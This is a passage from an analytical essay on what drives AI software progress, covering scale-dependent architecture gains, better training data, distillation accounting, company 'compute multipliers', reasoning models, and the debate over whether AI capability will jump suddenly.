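Byrnes argues that this explains most of the rapid software progress that Ho and colleagues found. A commenter on his post doubts that their method would produce this error. Their data include models of many sizes from after 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But compute rose over time, as the commenter also notes, so the growing value of the transformer could still appear in the fit as progress from new inventions.

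### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Anson Ho, who was lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that scale-dependent improvements probably explain much of the measured gain. His main objection is that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to leading models means extending the curves by at least five powers of ten. How much the gains depend on scale could change over that range.

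Over that distance, small errors in the exponents lead to very large errors in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the scale-invariant part stays at 2.6, the two major changes account for 85% of the gain at the bottom of that range and 91% at the top. The ranking of the changes is therefore much less uncertain than the total.

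A poorly tuned LSTM could also make the transformer look better than it is. To guard against this, Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates separately for each design, confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, and removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout alone lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

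They acknowledge that a more thorough search might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have made a similar effort for LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD, the older optimiser, much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found that the gap nearly disappeared with the right settings.

Earlier findings conflict on whether a new design can change the slope. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that LSTMs and another recurrent network had the same slope. Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between several transformer designs, including one that used an LSTM for part of the network. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs in speech models. Their result supports the comparison that matters most here, between LSTMs and transformers,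 using a different kind of data.

Translation results from the original 2017 transformer paper give a rough check on the size of the transformer's gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used them in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The smaller transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the best rival for English to French needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger transformer matched another rival that used about 50 times as much compute. They put the gain at 20 to 50 times. According to Forethought, the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study extrapolated a gain of about 91 times at 2017 budgets. The two estimates needn't match, because the tasks and rival systems were different, but the comparison suggests that the extrapolation is roughly the right size and perhaps somewhat high.

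The small improvements may also be underrated. The scaling exponent was 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat these as practically equal, but if the difference is real, the modern version's advantage would roughly double from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOP. Each component's gain would still be small, but their combined gain would grow with scale.

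Mixture-of-experts could be a third major change. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain rises with compute. The estimates disagree, but replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would reduce the four small components' share of the total to about 3%.

The largest omission is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which became important after the period the study covers. Forethought thinks this method has probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years, and suspects that its value depends heavily on scale. The method has nothing to reinforce if the model almost never finds a correct answer, and small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale,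 but nobody has done this for reinforcement learning, and Forethought describes the question as deeply uncertain.

### Why important ideas can look modest in small tests

An improvement whose benefit grows with compute will look weak in the small experiments that researchers normally run first. Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested this directly. They expected "compute-independent" techniques to help at every scale and "compute-dependent" ones to help mainly in large models.

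They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each technique, they measured how many training steps the model needed to match the basic version.

| Technique | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
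| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by making parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and did less harm in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. Neither produced a gain above 1, though, so the experiment doesn't show that either becomes useful with scale.

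The reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the losses. In the larger model, both techniques ended with a lower loss than the basic version. Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, the gains should therefore have been at least 1.

The results for the three compute-independent techniques fit the theory less well. Together they gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one, so their benefit may shrink with scale. Short training may also have distorted the results, since every run lasted 50,000 steps and the full-size version needs about 600,000 to converge. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

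Multi-query attention is a more convincing example of the same point. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, the technique gave almost no gain in training but cut the time a model needed to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious constraint. It became important as models grew, and Google used it in PaLM. Josephson, who co-wrote the Chicago study, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

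Tom Davidson objects that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though only a few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of advanced chips. That is small compared with training GPT-4, but far larger than anything most researchers could run a few years ago, and it may be large enough to reveal a steeper curve.

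Both could be right. Researchers can measure a slope without a full-scale run, but they need runs of several sizes across a wide enough range. Small tests can also overstate an idea's benefits. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Companies therefore need large experiments to find the ideas whose benefits small tests understate and to reject the ones whose benefits they overstate.

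### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example of several improvements working together. Sanderson and colleagues report that its training took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100 chips.

No single technique explains the difference. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. The models' training data also differed, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the differences in chips and methods but still use the 11-fold figure as the upper end of their estimate for mixture-of-experts. Their lower figure of 7 is more reliable because it comes from comparing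 models that used the same number of operations per token.

Sanderson and colleagues take the case as evidence that algorithms could keep improving if the supply of compute stopped growing, but it supports a weaker conclusion. DeepSeek used far less chip time than Meta but still needed millions of hours, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques were the ones that work best at scale.

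Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't consider DeepSeek-V3 a breakthrough. He expected a model as good as the leading American ones to cost 3 to 4 times less after about a year, as quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. He judged DeepSeek-V3 about 2 times worse than those models on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two gives a cost reduction of roughly 8 times, which he called "on trend".

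### How AI companies count improvements

In 2025, Amodei described progress as a stream of "compute multipliers". He said every leading company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and very occasionally finds one of about 10x. Companies then usually use the savings to train more capable models.

Whether small or large multipliers matter more depends on how often each kind appears. About 13 multipliers of 1.2 combine to give the same gain as one tenfold multiplier. Amodei guesses that the total gain is now about fourfold a year, which a company could reach with two medium multipliers of 2 or about eight small ones of 1.2.

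If the improvements overlap, more of them would be needed. In Gundlach and colleagues' test of four components, the combined gain was between 22% and 78% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, depending on how they read the training curves. If the same were true inside companies, a fourfold gain in a year from small improvements alone would take between 10 and 34 of them. That seems possible for a large research staff, but Amodei gives no counts, so outsiders can't check whether small or large improvements contribute more.

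Byrnes doubts the rate of 4 times a year, although he stresses that he has no experience of training language models. He divides progress into five categories:

| Category | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Transformers, optimisers, mixture-of-experts | Perhaps 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer itself |
| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but he gives no figure |
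| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Material written by experts, distillation | Important, but he gives no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well | Learning from human ratings, reasoning, images, tools | None |

His estimate for the learning algorithm is roughly 30% a year, far below Amodei's figure. He thinks double counting explains part of the difference. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more, the communication between chips slows them down, and the rate falls to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but the extra operations already appear in its training compute. Multiplying the improvement by the growth in compute would count the same work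 twice.

The available data are consistent with this. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed the rates developers reported for large training runs, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, with several near 40%. Developers therefore did a great deal of engineering to keep the rate roughly stable as systems grew.

Byrnes's case against Amodei is weaker on the size of the total gain. He argues that Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, partly because three tenfold multipliers would make 1,000. But Amodei gave 4 times a year as the current rate, and cited an estimate of 1.68 times a year from 2020. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 to 4, the total over the five years would be about 120-fold. This is still well above Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm, but hardware optimisation and longer context could plausibly explain much of the difference.

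The other objection is that researchers have tested too few improvements. The same commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't examined. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. One co-author replied that these techniques came after the period the study covers. The study is therefore much better evidence about the years up to 2023 than about the years since.

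Byrnes checked his categories against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2026, nanochat matched OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data.

These figures are guesses that Byrnes chose to match the total. But GPT-2 was already a transformer, and it was small enough that the Chinchilla rule would have made little difference, so the comparison mostly leaves out these two major changes and shows what other improvements can add up to over seven years. The largest of those in his breakdown is better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

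## How much of the gain is really better data?

Since 2019, better training data has probably saved more compute than better model designs, at least in small models. In the most direct test so far, six years of improvements to public training text gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from improvements to models. Large models may benefit less from better data, because filtering out poor text seems to help most when a model is small.

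Better data is an attractive explanation partly because model designs have changed so little. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold each year, so DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. He doubts that its newer components could explain such a large gain. He suggests better data and scale-dependent improvements as the likely explanations, but isn't sure that even these explain all of it.

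### Millidge's case for data

AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, so they should track compute, algorithms and data separately. He bases this on his experience in the field and says he doesn't have detailed evidence.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025. Its architecture is almost identical to that of Llama 2, from 2023, but it performs far better. He thinks a model trained on the kind of data used for Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with an unlimited supply of that data.

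Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter much more heavily and pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also use models to generate synthetic data, such as math problems, code and multiple-choice questions, some of it distilled from larger models.

Much of this data is "better" in that it is closer to what the benchmarks test. Millidge expects Llama 2 still contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. The size of the gain therefore depends on the test. Byrnes points out in the comments on his own post that Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which better training data improves only slightly. So Millidge's argument applies more to the newer estimates, which use benchmark scores.

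Published models rarely differ only in their training data, so the effect of better data is hard to isolate. One commenter on Byrnes's post noted that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as a sign of algorithmic gains that outsiders can't see. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, since the models differed in both data and methods.

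### Compute hidden in the larger model

Distillation can make a model look far more efficient than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, its "teacher", and took 3% as much compute to train. If BERT took 100 units of compute to train, DistilBERT took 3 and appears 33 times as efficient. But its developers needed BERT first, and training both models took 103 units.

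The saving is real if the teacher has other uses. If a developer distils ten such models from one teacher, each takes an average of 13 units, including its share of the teacher, so the gain is about 8-fold.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed or served many students, but only up to a compute budget that grew with the size of the student. Ordinary training was the better choice when the developer had to train a teacher for just one student. Given enough data or compute, distillation couldn't reach a lower loss than ordinary training. A stronger teacher sometimes even produced a worse student, because the student couldn't learn to imitate it well.

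Synthetic data creates a similar accounting problem. The usual count of a model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train and run the model that generated the data. Some measured software progress therefore comes from compute used on a different model.

Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the measured progress, since leaving out distilled models changed the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* only slightly. However, developers don't always disclose when they use distillation or synthetic data, so some such models may remain in the sample.

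It isn't even clear that synthetic data should count as data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated its own training data by playing against itself, and another commenter on Byrnes's post would credit this entirely to the algorithm. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to classify, because the method needs suitable problems, which are of little use without it.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new data

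Millidge proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (September 2026) ran a version of this experiment and published it on Patel's podcast website.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differed in optimisers, position encoding, normalisation and other components. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which was much larger and was filtered with a classifier (a model that sorts text) trained to predict which pages would improve performance.

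Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size for each combination at each budget. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
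| Newer corpus | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87× | 44× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | 15× |

Patel and Han report the first two rows and the yearly gain in the last row. The other figures follow from these by arithmetic. Together, the two improvements gave only about a third of the gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Measurement error doesn't easily explain the difference, because the error range for the joint gain is about 11 to 20 over six years, while multiplying even the low ends of the two separate ranges gives 26. Patel and Han mention that the joint gain isn't the product of the separate gains, but they don't explain the gap.

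The gap is surprising because they also conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They base this on benchmark scores from training each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once, at a single budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores.

But even if the effects of recipe and corpus on the score add up, their compute gains may not multiply. They would multiply if every combination's score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and all the lines had the same slope. The joint gain would then have been about 44-fold. The lines may instead bend or have different slopes. The newest recipe and corpus may also work less well together than the formula predicts, since the unexplained 12% includes such interactions as well as noise.

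Data still accounts for most of the gain if the joint figure is right. The 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 once the 2025 corpus is in place, whereas the 2025 corpus adds a factor of about 4 once the 2025 recipe is in place. Averaged over both orders, as in the earlier Shapley calculation, data accounts for 72% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale.

However, the experiment leaves out the two largest changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Every recipe was a transformer, and choosing the best model size each time removed the benefit of the Chinchilla rule. The result therefore shows that better data contributed more than the smaller improvements to models, which also contributed little in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

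It may also underrate those smaller improvements. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that the uncertainty about the model gains is larger than their error bars show. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants race to train a small model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset. METR (2026) found that by March 2026 entrants had cut the training time 31-fold by changing the architecture, optimiser and low-level code. The contest measures time on particular hardware, so the figure includes engineering gains that Patel and Han's count of operations can't show.

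### Would the gain survive in large models?

Patel and Han suspect that their data gains would shrink in models the size of Chinchilla, which used about 59,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, whereas a large one can absorb both.

Studies suggest that developers should filter training text less strictly as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best at small compute budgets, but lighter filtering worked better at larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when text is scarce and compute is plentiful enough, not filtering at all works best. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) gives a likely reason. Good text is limited and quickly loses value when a model trains on it repeatedly,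 so a developer with more compute has to accept a wider range of text.

Patel and Han add that leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. They argue that this makes strict filtering even more harmful. But the 2025 study found that the best filter loosened much more slowly when only the amount of text grew, not the model. Filtering may therefore remain useful for these models at larger compute budgets than Patel and Han expect.

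There is also some evidence that better data helps large models more. *ScalingFilter* (2024) relies on an earlier finding that loss falls faster with model size when the data is better. Both effects could be real if this one depends on having enough high-quality data.

The experiment also couldn't measure the benefit of having more text. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would have required more than 150 passes through OpenWebText. At that scale, the size of the newer corpora would be a large advantage in itself.

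Model research has a similar benefit that compute-equivalent gains measured at small scale don't capture. Patel and Han think its main contribution may have been to make larger training runs possible. Large runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and researchers have spent much of their effort preventing these problems. A more stable design may not improve a model that would have trained successfully without it.

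### nanochat

Karpathy's nanochat project gives a rough check from a different direction. Byrnes's guess at how its 600-fold cost saving over GPT-2 breaks down gives the following shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Source | Factor | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |

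Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold, and data accounts for 45% of it. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. Byrnes didn't test the data factor, but it is plausible because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected set of educational pages.

A later change to nanochat's training data provides a small test. In February 2026, lower-precision arithmetic and a larger batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) together cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, according to the *nanochat* leaderboard, a switch to a dataset from Nvidia cut it to 2.02 hours and the cost to about $48. The new dataset sped up training 1.37-fold, compared with 1.10-fold for the other two changes combined. This may slightly overstate the dataset's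 gain, because the February model beat GPT-2's score by a wider margin and so could have stopped training earlier.

### What kind of progress is data work?

Much of the progress in data has come from steady work that companies can buy. Millidge estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. He thinks it plausible that spending on data is growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, about as fast as spending on compute, though he says he lacks the figures to show it. If he is right, part of what looks like software progress depends on growing budgets, just as progress from compute does.

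He also thinks the need for so many expert examples suggests that current systems lack the general ability to learn that human-level AI would require, so he now expects such AI somewhat later. He sees signs that algorithms are starting to contribute more, especially through reinforcement learning, and thinks they may become the main source of progress as the easy improvements in data run out.

The supply of data may limit some of this work. Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selecting better from a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. They didn't test whether synthetic data can extend the supply. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that improvement will become harder once data surpasses the best human work, because developers will then have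 to create better examples instead of collecting them.

On the other hand, data work may be unusually easy to automate. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could test many improvements to a corpus by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Data could therefore improve much faster once AI systems do the research.

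Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an AI agent 11,000 chip-hours on H100s to find the best mixture of training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The best mixture that Hugging Face's own researchers had found, using more than 200,000 chip-hours, gave an average score of 58.8% on ten benchmarks. The agent trained 19 models and raised the average to 62.8%.

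The agent drew on the data pool that those researchers had spent months building. It also chose its best model using the same ten benchmarks, whose questions it could read, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. It spent several experiments trying to fix an apparent weakness that was actually a grading error, which it eventually found itself. Each training experiment took about 38 hours, so the agent spent most of its time waiting for results.

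## Do breakthroughs show up as sudden jumps in capability?

On broad measures of AI capability, breakthroughs have mostly appeared as faster progress rather than sudden jumps. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are the best-documented case. By one estimate, they improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen about twice as fast as before, but in a series of fairly small steps.

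### How a big idea can leave a smooth curve

Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and still work to some degree when a few are missing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns, which started out worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Many of the inventions that later led to muskets and rifles appeared quite suddenly, but guns as a whole improved gradually.

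An idea can also become more valuable as people invest in it. Growing compute budgets kept widening the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so the transformer, invented in 2017, kept adding to measured progress for years.

Indexes smooth the curve further. The ECI combines 37 benchmarks (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*), so a method that mainly helps with mathematics raises the index much less than it raises a mathematics score.

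Competition has a similar effect, because rival companies fill the gaps between each other's releases. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. New leaders now come more often, but each improves on the previous one by less.

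Smooth growth in AI capability can still cause a sudden change in AI's effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on prototypes

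In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, debated whether transformative AI would have weaker but still useful predecessors. Christiano thought it would, because if a team can build something impressive this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that version would already have been valuable.

He turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which currently doubles about every 25 years. If AI causes explosive growth, he expected output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

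Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come from finding the "secret sauce" that makes a technology work at all. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by giving an earlier failed one four times the wingspan. Similarly, he argued, a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse bomb beforehand to serve as a warning.

Christiano read the Wright brothers' story differently. He saw their aeroplane as a poor prototype that had to get much better before it mattered economically, which is why so few people were working on flight. He thought valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and large potential rewards attract many people to do it. A small team is therefore unlikely to find a decisive idea that takes little work in a field as crowded as machine learning.

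Yudkowsky agreed that big advances often take a lot of work, but thought 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough. He added that core research teams often don't scale well past about 50 people. He also argued that a new technology doesn't always have predecessors that can do part of the same job.

The aeroplane supports each side on a different measure, since the ability to fly arrived within a few years but commercial aviation took decades. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says flight arrived suddenly because few people were working on it and there were few stages between gliding and powered flight. AI clearly has no shortage of people working on it now. Yudkowsky's case therefore needs a threshold below which a system is of little use. Nuclear weapons have such a threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out.

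His main evidence that intelligence has such a threshold is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could have gone unselected. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would make such changes as soon as they found them. Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for science either, but for tasks like chipping hand axes, and that the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He conceded that training AI directly for generality should change the curve somewhat, but saw no reason to be confident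 that weaker but still useful systems would come first. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight, which seems right because each side could explain it.

Two other participants disagreed about whether the history of technology can settle the question. Rob Bensinger argued that the power of a first prototype depends on how that technology works, so little can be inferred about the first general AI from the modest effects of the first steam engine or telescope. Rohin Shah preferred to start from how often new technologies have made a sudden difference, which he put at 5% as an illustration. He would depart from that rate only if AI turned out to depend on something as new as nuclear physics was, and he saw no sign of this.

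AI progress since 2021 has mostly fitted Christiano's account. Chain-of-thought prompting, a weak prototype of reasoning models, was already useful two years before them. Yudkowsky has better examples in narrow fields. AlphaGo was a sudden improvement on earlier Go programs, and AlphaFold was a similar leap in predicting protein shapes.

The economic test has not been settled, and it may not accurately measure progress in AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulators can keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market. Economic growth could then stay slow even while AI improved steadily, and Christiano would lose the bet despite being right about the technology.

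### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 1 unit a year and then rose by 100 at once, that would be a 100-year jump. AI Impacts found ten events that produced a jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons.

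This count overstates how often a typical technology jumps. AI Impacts sought out cases that people already suspected of containing jumps, and it counted an event even if the event stood out on only one measure.

According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the study found that jumps usually happen where basic physical facts imply them, such as when people switch between methods of travel or communication. A jump in AI is still possible, but anyone predicting one needs a specific reason to expect it.

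### What reasoning models added

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering.

This gave developers two new ways to use compute. They could do more reinforcement learning, which at first took so little compute that they could increase it 10- or even 100-fold before total training compute doubled. They could also let a model write more tokens for each answer, which raises the cost of every answer.

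Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that the switch to reasoning equaled about a tenfold increase in training compute. This is one of the rare large multipliers that Amodei described, but it would still be easy to miss on a graph. If training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equaled about 11 months of ordinary progress.

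Ho and Berg attributed about half of the benefit to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data in 2025 and gave longer reasoning more of the credit. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had built it from. For each benchmark, his method was:

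1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, which gives a roughly straight line.
2. Find the score on that line at the number of tokens the older model wrote.
3. Count the gap between this score and the older model's actual score as the gain from reinforcement learning.
4. Count the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
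|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. Ho and Berg measured the effect of reinforcement learning by turning off the newer model's reasoning. But the newer model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the benefit they credited to reinforcement learning came from longer answers.

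Ord's figures come from a single pair of models. The straight lines can't continue forever, because scores stop at 100%. When he considered curves that level off instead, the gain from reinforcement learning was still the smaller of the two.

The split also depends on which factor is counted first, as did the earlier split between compute and software. Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long reasoning productively. If the older model would have gained little from writing 30 times as much, reinforcement learning was necessary for nearly all of the improvement.

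His analysis does show that much of the breakthrough's value came with an ongoing cost. Developers could lengthen the reasoning gradually as users became willing to pay for it, which may help explain why capability improved faster without a single large jump.

### GPT-5 and the limits of counting training compute

GPT-5 was a stronger model than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute. This suggests that training compute alone doesn't determine capability. Ord notes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as the original GPT-4, but OpenAI was disappointed with it and soon withdrew it.

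OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text after pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5 being larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

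Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the score without changing the model's ability. It also acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

GPT-5's progress still depended on compute, because reasoning uses more compute for every answer. GPT-4.5 isn't evidence that larger pre-training runs stopped working. A commenter replied to Ord that GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the tenfold increase for GPT-4.5 should have produced a smaller improvement. OpenAI's pre-training results have also improved again since GPT-5.3.

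### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI later found that it had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared steady and accelerating trends by how well each predicted results that the researchers had held back. Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

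However, the faster ECI trend seems to have started several months before o1-preview came out. There may be too few leading models to date the change precisely, or something else may have contributed. The slow progress of non-reasoning models is also weak evidence of what would have happened without reasoning models, because developers probably focused more on reasoning models after 2024.

The individual steps were small by AI Impacts' standard. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, 6 points higher than o1-mini had scored three months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply an earlier pace of about 8 points a year, at which a 6-point gain would take about nine months. The comparison overstates the jump because o1-mini was a smaller model.

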